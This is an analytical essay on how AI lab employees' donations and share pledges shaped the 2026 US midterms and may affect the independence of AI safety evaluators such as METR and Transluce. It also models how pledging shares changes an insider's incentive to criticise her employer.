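The clearest test of this money was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Fortune reported that it was the only race up to that point in which both sides of the AI debate had fought each other.

Outside groups spent roughly $27 million on Bores's race. Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million against him, and groups that favour AI safeguards spent more than $19 million supporting him. Public First's network alone spent around $15 million. Bores lost, although about 70% of the outside money supported him.

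Bores finished a narrow second to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million and failed to keep a supporter of AI regulation out of the seat, if that was its goal. It may have done better if it wanted to deter other politicians from sponsoring laws like the RAISE Act. John O'Farrell, a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, has accused his old colleagues of using the super PAC to intimidate politicians. The spending in support of Bores could still reassure future sponsors that someone would defend them.

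Insiders' donations mattered more to some groups in the campaign than to others. Ziegler and Cerón Uribe, researchers at rival companies, together gave the super PAC Dream NYC $990,000, equal to about 40% of the $2.48 million it spent on Bores. Public First spent more than staff gifts could cover. Its nonprofit arm, which received Anthropic's $40 million, passed nearly $10 million to its super PAC for Democrats.

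### How much of the safety money came from insiders?

AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on the elections by mid-October, according to an analysis shared with Axios and reported in Curi's *AI safety money floods into political races* (2026). The donors included Cerón Uribe and Aryan Bhatt of Redwood Research. Guardrails Alliance and its nonprofit had raised $11.7 million by then.

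Even if all the Anthropic staff gifts in the table had gone into that $48 million, they would make up only 11% of it. The OpenAI employees' money would add another one or two percentage points. Much of the rest came from Anthropic itself and from donors who don't work at a lab.

Jacob Eliosoff, an outsider who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund, told Curi that he started giving after he saw Leading the Future's early fundraising. He didn't want a repeat of 2024, when he thought cryptocurrency money had too much influence over what candidates said about regulation. Other donors gave a similar reason, that industry spending would frighten candidates into silence. These donors gave partly to make it safer for politicians to speak.

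Most of OpenAI's other executives gave very little. Gizmodo found that Sam Altman's largest contributions in 2025, apart from the $1 million he had promised Trump's inauguration fund after the 2024 election, were under $10,000 each.

Elon Musk gave far more than anyone else at an AI company. He spent at least $276 million to help Republicans between July and mid-October, according to Shultz, more than three times what all the AI super PACs spent on House and Senate races. The spending had no declared connection with AI safety, and much of it went to a super PAC supporting Ken Paxton, a Senate candidate in Texas.

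### The November results

Anger about data centres helped Democrats win control of Congress in November, as Chow reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026). Gage compared each network's results in *The AI Factions* (2026).

| Network | What happened in November |
|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Lost its competitive bets on three Republicans: Darline Graham, Aaron Flint and Laurie Buckhout. Won in safe seats and with the Democrat Jared Moskowitz in Florida |
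| Public First | Democrats Manny Rutinel, Brian Poindexter, Bob Brooks and Scott Wiener won. Four Republicans lost and one, Senator Pete Ricketts, won |
| Guardrails Alliance | All five candidates it opposed lost: four Republicans and the Democrat Jimmy Gomez |

Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and a candidate's party predicted the result better than her views on AI or who paid for her advertisements, so most of these results should not be credited to the money. Public First tried to build support in both parties, but its Democrats won while most of its Republicans lost. In Florida's 25th district, a Democrat backed by Leading the Future beat a Republican backed by Public First.

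Guardrails Alliance's perfect record is therefore less impressive than it looks, though a swing to the Democrats doesn't easily explain Gomez's defeat in Los Angeles. Some Democrats had warned that the group's attacks on other Democrats could help elect Republicans less willing to regulate AI.

Win rates can mislead even in a normal year. White pointed out that cryptocurrency super PACs spread small sums across safe seats and then boast about their win rates (*How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, 2026). The largest crypto network won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive races. Leading the Future also put most of its general-election money into safe seats.

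Supporters of regulation outspent their opponents despite having less money in the bank, so they weren't quite the underdogs they claimed to be. By Gage's count, super PACs favouring safety rules or opposing AI industry money spent $44.4 million, compared with $27.9 million on Leading the Future's side. The latter figure excludes Leading the Future's reserve of more than $20 million. In October, Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

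None of the main groups is giving up. Leading the Future said that "2028 will show who actually cares", and Anthropic's staff will have far more to spend by then. They gave their $5.29 million before the company's shares were listed. Those who have pledged about $23 billion in stock to charity probably still own at least that much in unpledged stock, because the company matches pledges only up to half of an employee's equity. One percent of $23 billion would be $230 million before tax, about three times what all the AI super PACs spent in 2026.

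## Does insiders' money make the groups it funds less critical?

Transluce, a nonprofit that tests AI models, is one of very few groups to publish how much of its revenue comes from lab employees. Anthropic's staff supplied 32% of it in 2025 and OpenAI's staff another 6%, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. Transluce could spend all of these donations as it liked, but it could lose almost a third of its revenue if a harsh report on Claude, Anthropic's model, offended enough of Anthropic's staff.

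That creates a risk of grantee capture, in which a funded group changes its agenda or softens its criticism to suit its funder's interests, whether or not the funder asks it to. The percentages don't show that Transluce has done this. Capture can happen in several ways, some much easier to detect than others.

### How a gift could soften criticism

| Route | How it would work | What would reveal it |
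|---|---|---|
| Explicit conditions | The donor forbids a topic or approves reports before publication | Grant agreements, or staff who have seen them |
| Self-censorship | Staff drop a harsh finding because they hope for another gift | Drafts that are tougher than the published reports, or criticism that softens after a gift and returns when the money stops |
| Selection | Donors pick groups that already agree with them | Funded groups that held the same views before the gift, while harsher groups stay poor |
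| Shared social circles | Evaluators find it hard to think badly of their friends | Harsher conclusions from people who see the same evidence but have no friends at the lab |
| Share ownership | The group loses money if its report lowers the lab's share price | The group's accounts, and the dates on which it sold donated shares |

Explicit conditions on donations are probably rare among serious groups. Transluce, for example, refuses any funding that would give a donor editorial control or put a subject off limits. But an engineer who wants kinder reports can influence a group without setting conditions, because its director knows the engineer can stop giving.

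Donors can make the public debate milder by choosing which groups to fund, even if no group changes its views. Suppose they give $5 million to a mild critic of Anthropic and nothing to a fierce one. Both groups are as outspoken as before, but the mild one can now hire 20 people. A researcher who compared funded groups with unfunded ones would find the funded ones milder and might wrongly conclude that the money had changed them. To test that, she would need to follow the same groups before and after a gift.

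### Corporate gifts and public comments

Economists have done this with companies and the nonprofits they support. Before finalising most rules, US federal agencies must publish a proposal and consider public comments. For *Hall of Mirrors* (2021), Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues collected the vast majority of the comments submitted between 2003 and 2016 and matched them with tax records of donations by the charitable foundations of large US companies.

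In the year after a company's foundation gave money to a nonprofit, the nonprofit was 76% more likely to comment on the same rule as the company. The researchers compared the same company and nonprofit in different years, so a long-standing shared interest can't explain the increase. The absolute increase could still be small. If the two would normally have commented together on 10 of 1,000 rules, a donation would raise that to about 18.

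The researchers also used language-processing software to compare comments on the same rule. Recent grantees' comments resembled their donor's more closely than other nonprofits' comments did, and the resemblance was strongest in the year after a gift. The researchers checked that the similar wording didn't conceal opposite opinions. When a recent grantee had commented, the agency's discussion of its final rule was closer to what the donor company had written.

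These results could mean that nonprofits sell their opinions, which Bertrand and colleagues call "comments for sale", or that companies find nonprofits that already agree with them on an upcoming rule and pay for the staff time to say so. The researchers can't rule out the second, more innocent explanation, but it would require companies to time their gifts very precisely. Even then, regulators who didn't know about the donation would overestimate how much independent support the company had.

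Some individual cases look worse. After a professional body for children's dentists received $1 million from the Coca-Cola Foundation, it stopped describing soft drinks as "a significant factor" in tooth decay and started calling the evidence "unclear".

This is the best statistical evidence on grantee capture, but it applies only partly to lab employees. A corporate foundation belongs to a company that wants something from the regulator, but an engineer who gives away her own shares may want the opposite of what her employer wants, as the OpenAI researchers who funded Guardrails Alliance did. Most corporate giving doesn't seem to be political either; *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) estimates that 6.3% of it may be politically motivated.

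On the other hand, Anthropic's employees all own its stock, and many know one another. A safety group that offends one donor can usually find another, but a report that seriously damaged Anthropic might offend dozens of donors at once.

Someone could repeat the study for AI by comparing safety groups' comments on proposed AI rules with Anthropic's, before and after the groups received money from its employees. It would be hard to find out which groups received how much, because donor-advised funds hide this. If more groups published annual percentages like Transluce's, that would be enough to start.

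### Who steered the civil rights movement?

Historians and sociologists have asked a similar question about the US Black civil rights movement. In *Channeling Black Insurgency* (1986), J. Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert compared the growth of foundation grants with the course of Black protest from the 1950s to 1980. They found that foundations mostly responded to protest rather than starting it, and favoured moderate organisations with professional staff. The best-funded part of the movement could therefore become more moderate even if no organisation softened its position.

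This applies well to insiders' giving, because it doesn't depend on donors being companies or on anyone acting in bad faith. Engineers who each fund the group they find most sensible could have the same effect. But the study follows one movement through a period when laws, public opinion and the movement's own goals were also changing, so it is hard to say how much the money mattered.

Megan Ming Francis describes more direct pressure in *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019). In the 1920s the NAACP, the leading civil rights organisation, put much of its effort into fighting lynching and mob violence. It then received support from the American Fund for Public Service, which Charles Garland had set up with an inheritance he didn't want. Francis uses letters and other contemporary records to argue that the fund's board pushed the NAACP towards a legal campaign on education, at the expense of its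 work on racial violence. She calls this "movement capture".

The legal historian John Fabian Witt disagreed with her in a published exchange. He argued that the NAACP also influenced the fund, since James Weldon Johnson, who led the NAACP, sat on the fund's board. The NAACP may also have changed direction because an anti-lynching bill failed in the Senate in 1922, which was a good reason to look for another strategy. The legal campaign eventually led to the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling against school segregation. The archives show that the funder had strong opinions and that the NAACP's priorities changed, but people can reasonably disagree about whether the first caused the second.

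Garland's money resembles an insider's gift more than a corporate grant does, because it was one person's fortune and he had no business to protect. If Francis is right, a well-meaning donor can redirect a group without making it less critical. A safety group might criticise Anthropic as sharply as before while moving its staff from campaigning to technical tests. Counting the group's critical statements would not reveal this change, so a researcher would also need to look at its budget.

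The fund's board could bargain over a whole programme of work. A few hundred engineers giving separately would struggle to do that. Advisers such as Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy, which recommend grants to many donors at once, are much better placed to bargain than those engineers.

### What safety groups accept

AI safety groups have adopted very different rules on this money.

| Group | Donations from lab employees | Money or services from labs |
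|---|---|---|
| METR | Refuses them | Takes no money, but uses the labs' models free of charge |
| Transluce | Accepts them and publishes the percentage | Allows paid evaluations, though it had done none by November 2026 |
| Epoch AI | States no rule on its funding page | Has worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | Refuses them | Refuses donations |

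In March 2026 Transformer, which the Tarbell Center publishes, found no published policy at three other groups (the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI) on donations from lab employees. A group without a published policy may still turn down awkward gifts, but outsiders can't check whether it does.

METR told Transformer in March that it refused money from AI companies, their executives and people it worked with directly on major risk decisions, and that it was usually stricter in practice. Its website now states a broader rule, that METR can't accept donations "made by or at the direction of" employees of frontier AI companies. The words "at the direction of" prevent an engineer from getting around the rule by advising her donor-advised fund to pay METR.

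METR can afford to be strict about which funding it accepts because it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. A group in Transluce's position would have to replace 38% of its income to be equally strict.

The rule also covers only employees, not investors. METR lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommendations among its sources of support, and that fund distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, an Anthropic shareholder. It also lists Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of Eric Schmidt, who, like Tallinn, invested in Anthropic's first funding round. So METR would turn down $1,000 from a junior Anthropic engineer but can accept hundreds of thousands of dollars from an early investor in the company. One argument for this distinction is that METR's staff may have to question the engineer's colleagues, whereas Tallinn doesn't work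 at Anthropic and wants a halt to training, though he has far more money at stake.

Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists donors who gave at least $70,000, along with its larger paid projects. Epoch AI says that before taking a project, it asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it can publish. Its dependence on one donor, Coefficient Giving, matters more than its dependence on lab customers. Coefficient Giving has given it about $47.8 million since 2022, roughly 96% of the donations with listed amounts.

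### Anthropic's rule for its reviewers

Anthropic has its own reasons to care who funds its critics, since a review is less convincing if the reviewer seems to be paid by the company. Transformer reported that the safety policy Anthropic published in February 2026 required outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the policy, said that Anthropic's staff could become major donors to such reviewers, which would be in tension with that rule. He wrote that many of the staff were "socially integrated into the AI safety community".

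Anthropic described its test more fully in October, when it gave a team from METR the kind of access its own employees have. The company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. A group that gets a third of its income from Anthropic's staff, and none from Anthropic, could argue that it meets this test.

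The company's match weakens that argument. Under the 3-to-1 match, three-quarters of an employee's gift to a tester began as stock that Anthropic issued for the purpose. The employee chooses the recipient, so Anthropic can't cut off a tester that embarrasses it. But the tester still depends on Anthropic's shares and their price. A sensible rule would count matched gifts towards a tester's financial dependence on the company.

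The evaluators' own minimum standards also set no specific limit on donations from a lab's staff. In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 researchers and others said that labs shouldn't own or govern their evaluators, do other significant business with them or make payment depend on the findings. They also asked evaluators to disclose and reduce conflicts of interest.

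### Groups that own lab shares

A charity that holds donated Anthropic stock benefits when Anthropic does well. If a charity that tests AI models holds $3 million of the stock and publishes a report that helps lower the price by 10%, it loses $300,000. Few reports would move the price of a company that size, so the temptation to soften one is probably weak. But the charity can easily avoid it by not keeping the stock, and outsiders who hear that the charity owns the stock may not bother to read the report.

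Transluce holds no equity in AI developers or other assets directly tied to their value. Epoch AI invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, within a diversified portfolio, and says that gains would give it more money in scenarios where its work matters most. This is a reasonable hedge, since rapid AI progress would probably raise both the value of the stocks and the demand for Epoch AI's research. But it also gives Epoch AI some financial stake in the pace of AI progress, which it is responsible for assessing.

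Groups can also depend on lab shares indirectly, through a funder. In September 2026 Kevin Bass, a hostile critic of Anthropic, alleged that Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, held more than $7.7 billion of Anthropic stock. Bass (2026) concluded that METR was effectively on Anthropic's payroll. He gave no source for the figure, and two months later the couple's spokesman declined to name the nonprofit that received their Anthropic stake.

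Even if Bass is right about the shares, his conclusion about METR is weak, because METR does not name Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving among its funders. The allegation would matter more for Epoch AI, which gets most of its donations from Coefficient Giving. But the couple behind Good Ventures has publicly complained that Anthropic is racing, so a grantee would hardly need to praise Anthropic to please them.

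A lab can also own part of a company that evaluates its rival. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, pointed out that OpenAI named Goodfire, an AI research company, as one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025. If Anthropic still holds that stake, Goodfire might be tempted to be too hard on OpenAI.

### Friends, jobs and access

Some critics think donations are a fairly minor problem compared with personal ties. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably require METR to withdraw from judging Anthropic.

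The funder Coefficient Giving acknowledges in its *Conflict of Interest Policy* that many of its team members have close personal ties to organisations that benefit from its grants. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) asks how people would react if BP and Shell had evaluators with links like these. He gives the example of Page Hedley, who worked at OpenAI and Longview Philanthropy before co-founding Guidelight, an organisation in the AI Evaluator Forum.

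A lab job may tempt an evaluator more than donations to her employer do. She might never meet the engineers who donate, but a job with lab equity could make her rich. METR disclosed that someone who worked on its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic had been in talks with the company about a job. Bak-Coleman objects that the forum's checklist covers only whether evaluators work for the lab during the assessment, so METR could correctly answer "No". Some medical and scientific journals require disclosure of ties from the previous several years.

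Anthropic also has leverage over evaluators because it decides who sees its unreleased models, and an evaluator that loses access has much less to publish. All of these pressures would remain even if no insider donated. If evaluators turned out to be lenient toward Anthropic, employees' gifts would therefore not necessarily be the cause.

METR's record doesn't look especially lenient. Its October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in the company's models was low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough. METR found the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment. An evaluator beholden to Anthropic would probably have been less critical, though no one knows whether one with no friends there would have been more so.

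### The Center for AI Safety attacks Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety organised a public attack on the company. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accused Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public", and concluded that it was "not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reported that the center also accused Anthropic of dropping its unilateral commitments to pause and of lobbying to weaken safety bills. More than 1,000 people signed the statement within a week, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*.

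The timing of the groups' criticism is evidence against the simple claim that insiders' money buys their silence. The leaders of MIRI, PauseAI US and the Future of Life Institute, along with the center's own director, Dan Hendrycks, signed the statement calling Anthropic reckless in the week of the company's listing. Safety groups had known for a year that Anthropic's staff might soon have billions to give away, so this was an especially bad time to criticize the company if they were all trying to stay on good terms with these donors.

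Most of these people had little funding to lose, however. Donors from Anthropic were never likely to fund PauseAI US, and the Future of Life Institute already has Vitalik Buterin's money. The center hasn't published how much it receives from lab employees, if anything, so outsiders can't tell whether it risked losing income.

Geoffrey Irving's signature is more relevant because he is chief scientist of Resolution, which has a large grant from Coefficient Giving, whose main donors were early investors in Anthropic. But Moskovitz, one of those donors, was making a similar complaint about Anthropic that same week, so he may have welcomed Irving's. If he did, the signature doesn't show that Resolution is independent of its donors.

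Donors who dislike Anthropic could also push a group to be harsher than the evidence supports. Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, signed the statement and is one of METR's named donors. METR should be wary of trying to please him, as well as Anthropic's engineers. Igor Babuschkin, who also signed, co-founded xAI, an Anthropic competitor.

Nobody from METR, Epoch AI, Transluce or Redwood Research is among the roughly 90 people named on the statement's website, but this is little evidence that funding kept them quiet. Evaluators have a good reason to avoid signing attacks on a company they assess, whoever funds them. Most of the employees' shares were also still locked up in November. A fairer test will come around 2028, when some groups will have received large gifts and will be hoping for more.

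Transluce could provide an early test of whether insiders' money softens criticism. It gets five times as much money from Anthropic's employees as from OpenAI's, so if donations have this effect, it should be gentler on Claude than on ChatGPT. Claude might also simply be safer, so a researcher would need to compare Transluce's findings with those of groups that take no money from AI lab employees. If only Transluce consistently rated Claude more favourably, that would be a warning sign.

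### Which remedies would help?

The easiest remedy to recommend is for groups to sell donated shares on the day they arrive. A group that does this no longer has a direct stake in the lab and gives up only the chance of a later gain. Many groups will receive cash anyway, because the donor-advised fund can sell the shares first. But if the rest of the fund stays in Anthropic stock, next year's grant still depends on the share price, and the group's director may know that.

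A cap on each donor might not make a group less dependent on one lab's employees. If Transluce took no more than 5% of its revenue from any one person, seven Anthropic employees could still supply the whole 32%. A cap on total donations from everyone connected with one lab would work better, and it should include investors and former employees who still hold shares. But with a 20% limit and no new donors, Transluce would have had to turn away almost half of what Anthropic's employees gave it, and its budget would have shrunk by 15%.

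In a blind pooled fund, donors pay into a common pot and the groups don't learn whose money they receive, so a group's director can't tailor a report to a particular donor. But if she knows that most of the money comes from Anthropic insiders, she can still guess what would upset them, and she also has a fund manager to please. METR takes money from Longview's pooled funds. It bans gifts made "at the direction of" lab employees, but this seems to allow money from a pool that employees paid into, provided they didn't choose METR.

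Disclosure is easy, and every group that evaluates or criticises labs should publish at least what Transluce does. Bertrand and colleagues attribute much of the harm to regulators not knowing about the donations, which disclosure addresses directly. But it doesn't make a group's director less afraid of losing the money. Groups also need to define carefully which donors count. Transluce counts donors who worked for an AI developer when they gave, so it leaves out an engineer who donates the day after resigning, even if she still owns $10 million in Anthropic shares.

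A large gift paid all at once is probably the best protection against self-censorship. If an engineer gives a testing group $5 million today instead of $1 million a year for five years, she has no later payments to withhold if the group criticises her employer. But she also can't cut off funding if the group does poor work. Giving that much at once may also be harder for her, though less so if she has already put shares in a donor-advised fund.

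Evaluators could also get money from sources other than donors. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be paid fairly for their work. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, but Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) notes that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit evaluators and fund them independently of the labs. Evaluators could then do without both lab fees and gifts from lab employees. Such a body is very unlikely to fund a campaign to stop Anthropic from training its next model, so the fiercest critics will still need private donors.

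## Does pledging shares make a donor readier to criticise the lab, or less?

After an engineer pledges shares, a fall in her employer's share price hurts her charities as well as her. If she expects her criticism to cause a fall, the pledge may give her a new reason to keep quiet. But once she has given the shares away, she has less wealth of her own to protect, and the company can't take the gift back.

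### What a 1% fall would cost

Suppose an employee holds shares worth W and pledges a fraction p of them, and her company adds m shares for each one she pledges. She expects speaking out to cut the share price by a fraction d. She would then lose d(1 − p)W, and her charities would lose dpW(1 + m).

Suppose she has $10 million in shares, pledges half with a 3-to-1 match and expects a 1% fall. She would lose $50,000 on the $5 million she is keeping, and the charities would lose $200,000 of the $20 million they were going to get. These amounts would be different for other pledges.

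| What she pledges from $10 million | She loses | Charities lose | Combined loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Half, with no match | $50,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| A quarter, with a 1-to-1 match | $75,000 | $50,000 | $125,000 |
| Half, with a 3-to-1 match | $50,000 | $200,000 | $250,000 |
| 80%, with no match, like the Anthropic founders | $20,000 | $80,000 | $100,000 |

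If a donor cares only about her own money, pledging half her shares halves her reason to stay silent. If she also cares about the charities, the effect depends on how much. Suppose she values a dollar for them as much as v dollars of her own, and a match adds m dollars of stock for each dollar she pledges. Before the pledge, a 1% fall in the share price cost her one cent on each of those pledged dollars. Afterwards, it costs the charities 1 + m cents, which she counts as v(1 + m) cents of her own. The pledge therefore gives her more reason to stay silent whenever v(1 + m) is greater than 1. With a 3-to-1 match, this happens if she values a charity's dollar at more than 25 cents of her own.

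Most willing donors probably value $4 for charity more than $1 for themselves, because otherwise they wouldn't make that trade. In this simple model, anyone who pledges for the charities' sake then has more to lose from a fall in the share price, though someone who pledges mainly because her colleagues are doing it may not.

### Can one employee move the price?

The assumed 1% fall is the weak point. Anthropic listed at about $1.5 trillion, so a 1% fall would erase $15 billion of its value, and very few essays by engineers could cause that. According to Canelakes, the shares opened at $111.50, closed their first day nearly 13% lower and fell another 8.5% the next day. A 1% effect would be hard even to detect among swings that large.

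The Center for AI Safety published its statement calling Anthropic unsafe on 18 November. Anthropic priced its shares that day at $83, above the $70 to $78 range it had advertised to investors. The price might have been higher without the statement, but investors clearly weren't very frightened.

Research on divestment campaigns, in which investors sell a company's shares in protest, also suggests small effects. *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (Brigitte Roth Tran, 2017) describes a study of pension funds that announced they would divest from companies operating in apartheid South Africa. Only the first announcement significantly lowered share prices. An engineer has far less money than a pension fund, but she may have information that investors lack. Proof that her company had hidden a dangerous test result could do more damage than any pension fund's announcement.

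Suppose she thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that her criticism sets off a 10% fall in the share price. That is an expected fall of 0.01%, or an expected loss of $500 for her and $2,000 for her charities. Few people would withhold a warning they believed in to avoid losses that small.

An impartial donor might also count the losses to her colleagues' charities. At $95 a share, Anthropic employees' pledges and the company's match are worth about $76 billion, so an expected fall of 0.01% in the share price would cost those charities $7.6 million. That argument applies equally to an engineer who has pledged nothing. A colleague could sincerely tell her that her essay criticising the lab might take money from poor households, and she may well hear this in a company where about half the staff have pledged.

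Ho, a former OpenAI researcher who had just started a company, told Fortune (2026) that his locked-up OpenAI shares were a "huge proportion" of his net worth and that he was stressed about them, though he suspected most of his former colleagues didn't dwell on their equity. Despite his own stake, he talked publicly about the labs' weak economics, including how little they earn from the value their models create. Those comments were about business, however, and an employee might think harder before accusing a lab of endangering people.

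### Her job matters more than the share price

Dismissal is a much bigger financial risk. Suppose the engineer also has $3 million in unvested shares and plans to give half of them with the 3-to-1 match. If the company fires her, she loses the $1.5 million she meant to keep and her charities lose $6 million. Even a 5% chance of dismissal costs her an expected $75,000 and the charities $300,000, which is 150 times the cost of the 0.01% fall.

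She would also lose any future stock grants, some of which she might have given away, and the company's match on those donations. If she has pledged vested shares but not yet transferred them, the programme's terms determine whether she keeps the match after leaving, and she should check those terms before she publishes anything.

The pledge therefore gives a donor more to lose by criticising the lab, mostly because she could lose her job. An employee who works at a lab in order to give, as some effective altruists do, has an especially strong reason to avoid being fired. She can tell herself, perhaps correctly, that keeping quiet for two more years will fund a research team.

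The donor can weigh the expected loss to her charities against any good her criticism would do. If the charities work on AI safety, she can compare the two fairly directly. An expected loss of $300,000 might leave a safety group with one fewer researcher for a year. If her warning has a decent chance of making the lab run a test it would otherwise skip, she could reasonably decide that the warning is worth more.

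A donor who has pledged shares to GiveDirectly and is deciding whether to criticise the lab has to weigh money for poor families against a possible reduction in AI risk, and there is no obvious way to compare the two. A pledge to an unrelated cause could therefore keep her quieter than a pledge to the lab's critics would.

### After the shares have moved

The case that giving frees people to speak is strongest when the gift is complete. If an engineer has already transferred her shares to a donor-advised fund, her employer can't take them back even if it fires her, so she can criticise the company without putting her pledge at risk.

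But the fund may still hold the lab's stock, so a fall in the price would hurt the charities as much as before. The table shows how a 1% fall would affect the engineer who gives half of her $10 million with the 3-to-1 match.

| What has happened to the shares | She loses | Charities lose | Can she cancel the gift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She has made a revocable pledge | $50,000 | $200,000 | Yes |
| The fund has the shares and the match | $50,000 | $200,000 | No |
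| The fund has sold them and diversified | $50,000 | $0 | No |
| The fund and the engineer have both sold everything | $0 | $0 | No |

The figures for the revocable pledge hold only if she keeps it. If she would break it as soon as she ran short of money, she still has the full $10 million to protect. A generous donor could instead give extra shares to make up for a fall in their value.

Diversifying reduces the charities' exposure to the share price far more than making the gift irrevocable does. Dario Amodei can't take back the 4.6 million shares already in donor-advised funds, but a 1% fall from $87.64 a share would still reduce their value by about $4 million.

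Until the lockup ends, most Anthropic employees can't diversify, so their charities are fully exposed to the company's share price. After that, someone who wants to speak freely could ask her fund to sell. She should ask well before she publishes, because US law forbids insiders to trade on important information that the public doesn't have.

A donor who gives away a fortune in shares may not become as free to criticise the lab as the dollar amounts suggest. People often judge a loss as a proportion of what they own, so a 1% fall in the share price may feel as bad to her with $1 million in shares as with $10 million. Someone who gives away nearly everything also needs her salary more than a colleague who kept enough to retire on. The donor best placed to criticise her employer has probably given away a lot but kept a few years' living expenses outside its stock.

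### The case for keeping AI shares

A serious argument against selling is that if AI advances quickly, safety groups may need much more money, and AI companies' shares will probably be worth much more. A donor who keeps the shares will then have the most to give when the need is greatest. Roth Tran calls this strategy mission hedging. One of her examples is a lung cancer charity that invests in tobacco companies so that it has more to spend if smoking rises.

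In Roth Tran's model, a foundation invests its money, an outside shock changes both the returns and the size of the problem, and the foundation then spends what it has. Let r be the return on the objectionable company's shares, s the return on another investment, and U the good that one more dollar would do. For each dollar that the foundation moves into the company's shares, its expected benefit changes by

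E[U] × E[r − s] + Cov(U, r − s)

The first part is the average difference in returns, multiplied by the average good a dollar does. The second part, the covariance, is positive if the company's shares tend to do better than the alternative when money is most useful. An ordinary investor ignores the covariance because a dollar buys her roughly the same things however the shares perform.

Suppose a donor has $1 million, fast and slow AI progress are equally likely, and a dollar spent on AI safety does three times as much good if progress is fast.

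| | Fast progress | Slow progress | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good done by each dollar | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Value of $1 million in lab shares | $1.75 million | $0.25 million | $1 million |
| Value of $1 million in a diversified fund | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Good done with the lab shares | 5.25 million | 0.25 million | 2.75 million |
| Good done with the diversified fund | 3 million | 1 million | 2 million |

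Both investments are worth $1 million on average, but the lab shares do 37.5% more good. If a dollar instead did three times as much good when progress was slow, the lab shares would do only 1.25 million units of good on average, and the donor should sell.

So a great deal depends on when money is most useful. Very fast progress could make safety work more urgent but leave too little time to hire people or finish research. Anthropic's charitable promises, including the founders', come to about $284 billion at $95 a share, all in one company's stock. If that stock rises sharply because of fast progress, other donors will be rich too, and an extra dollar may not achieve much. If it crashes, safety groups could be desperate for money. AI safety as a whole probably relies too much on AI stock as a hedge already, even if that hedge would suit a single foundation with no other links to AI.

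An employee's own company may also be the wrong one to own shares in. Suppose she works at Anthropic because she thinks it is more careful than its rivals. If Anthropic pulls ahead, its shares will rise in the situation that worries her least. She would do better with shares in a competitor, or in the chipmakers that supply the whole industry. Roth Tran suggests using related companies and stock options instead of shares in the objectionable company.

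Some people object that anyone who wants to slow AI down shouldn't profit from it. Roth Tran answers that buying shares from another investor gives the company no money, and that foundations are usually too small to affect its behaviour. She cites a model in which green investors had to account for at least 20% of the investment in a polluting company before they could push it to adopt cleaner technology.

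That reassurance is weaker for Anthropic, where the shares promised to charity make up about 17% of the company. However, safety groups will get only some of those shares, and the 20% figure came from a model of pollution.

Donors' disapproval is another risk. Roth Tran found that 64% of US private foundations received no donations in 2011, so they had no outside donors to offend. Most AI safety groups depend on donations and could lose supporters by holding lab stock. Roth Tran told the American Economic Association that the strategy was "a specific strategy for specific foundations".

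Mission hedging keeps the charities exposed to the share price, which is the main problem for an insider deciding whether to speak out. In a footnote, Roth Tran warns that staff might fight a company less hard if they know that its shares help to pay their salaries. A donor who keeps her shares for the good of AI safety could likewise be tempted to criticise the lab less.

The conflict is milder for some kinds of work. Roth Tran points out that research into capturing carbon need not reduce an oil company's sales, whereas a campaign that gets people to quit smoking hurts tobacco companies. Similarly, research on making models safer could leave a lab's profits unchanged or even raise them, but a successful campaign to stop the lab training its next model would probably lower its share price. The campaigners would need less money after winning, but they might dislike losing funding as they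 got close.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until 2024, OpenAI used equity to restrict speech far more directly. Departing employees had to sign an agreement that banned them from acknowledging it existed and from ever criticising the company. Kelsey Piper revealed this in Vox in May 2024. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, she wrote that people who refused to sign, or who later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, probably worth millions of dollars.

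Under those terms, critics risked losing all of their own shares, rather than just seeing a tiny change in the share price. If the terms had applied to the engineer with $10 million, and her company had offered the 3-to-1 match, refusing to sign could have cost her $5 million and her charities $20 million. OpenAI probably couldn't have taken back shares donated to a donor-advised fund, but it didn't let its staff donate equity directly at the time.

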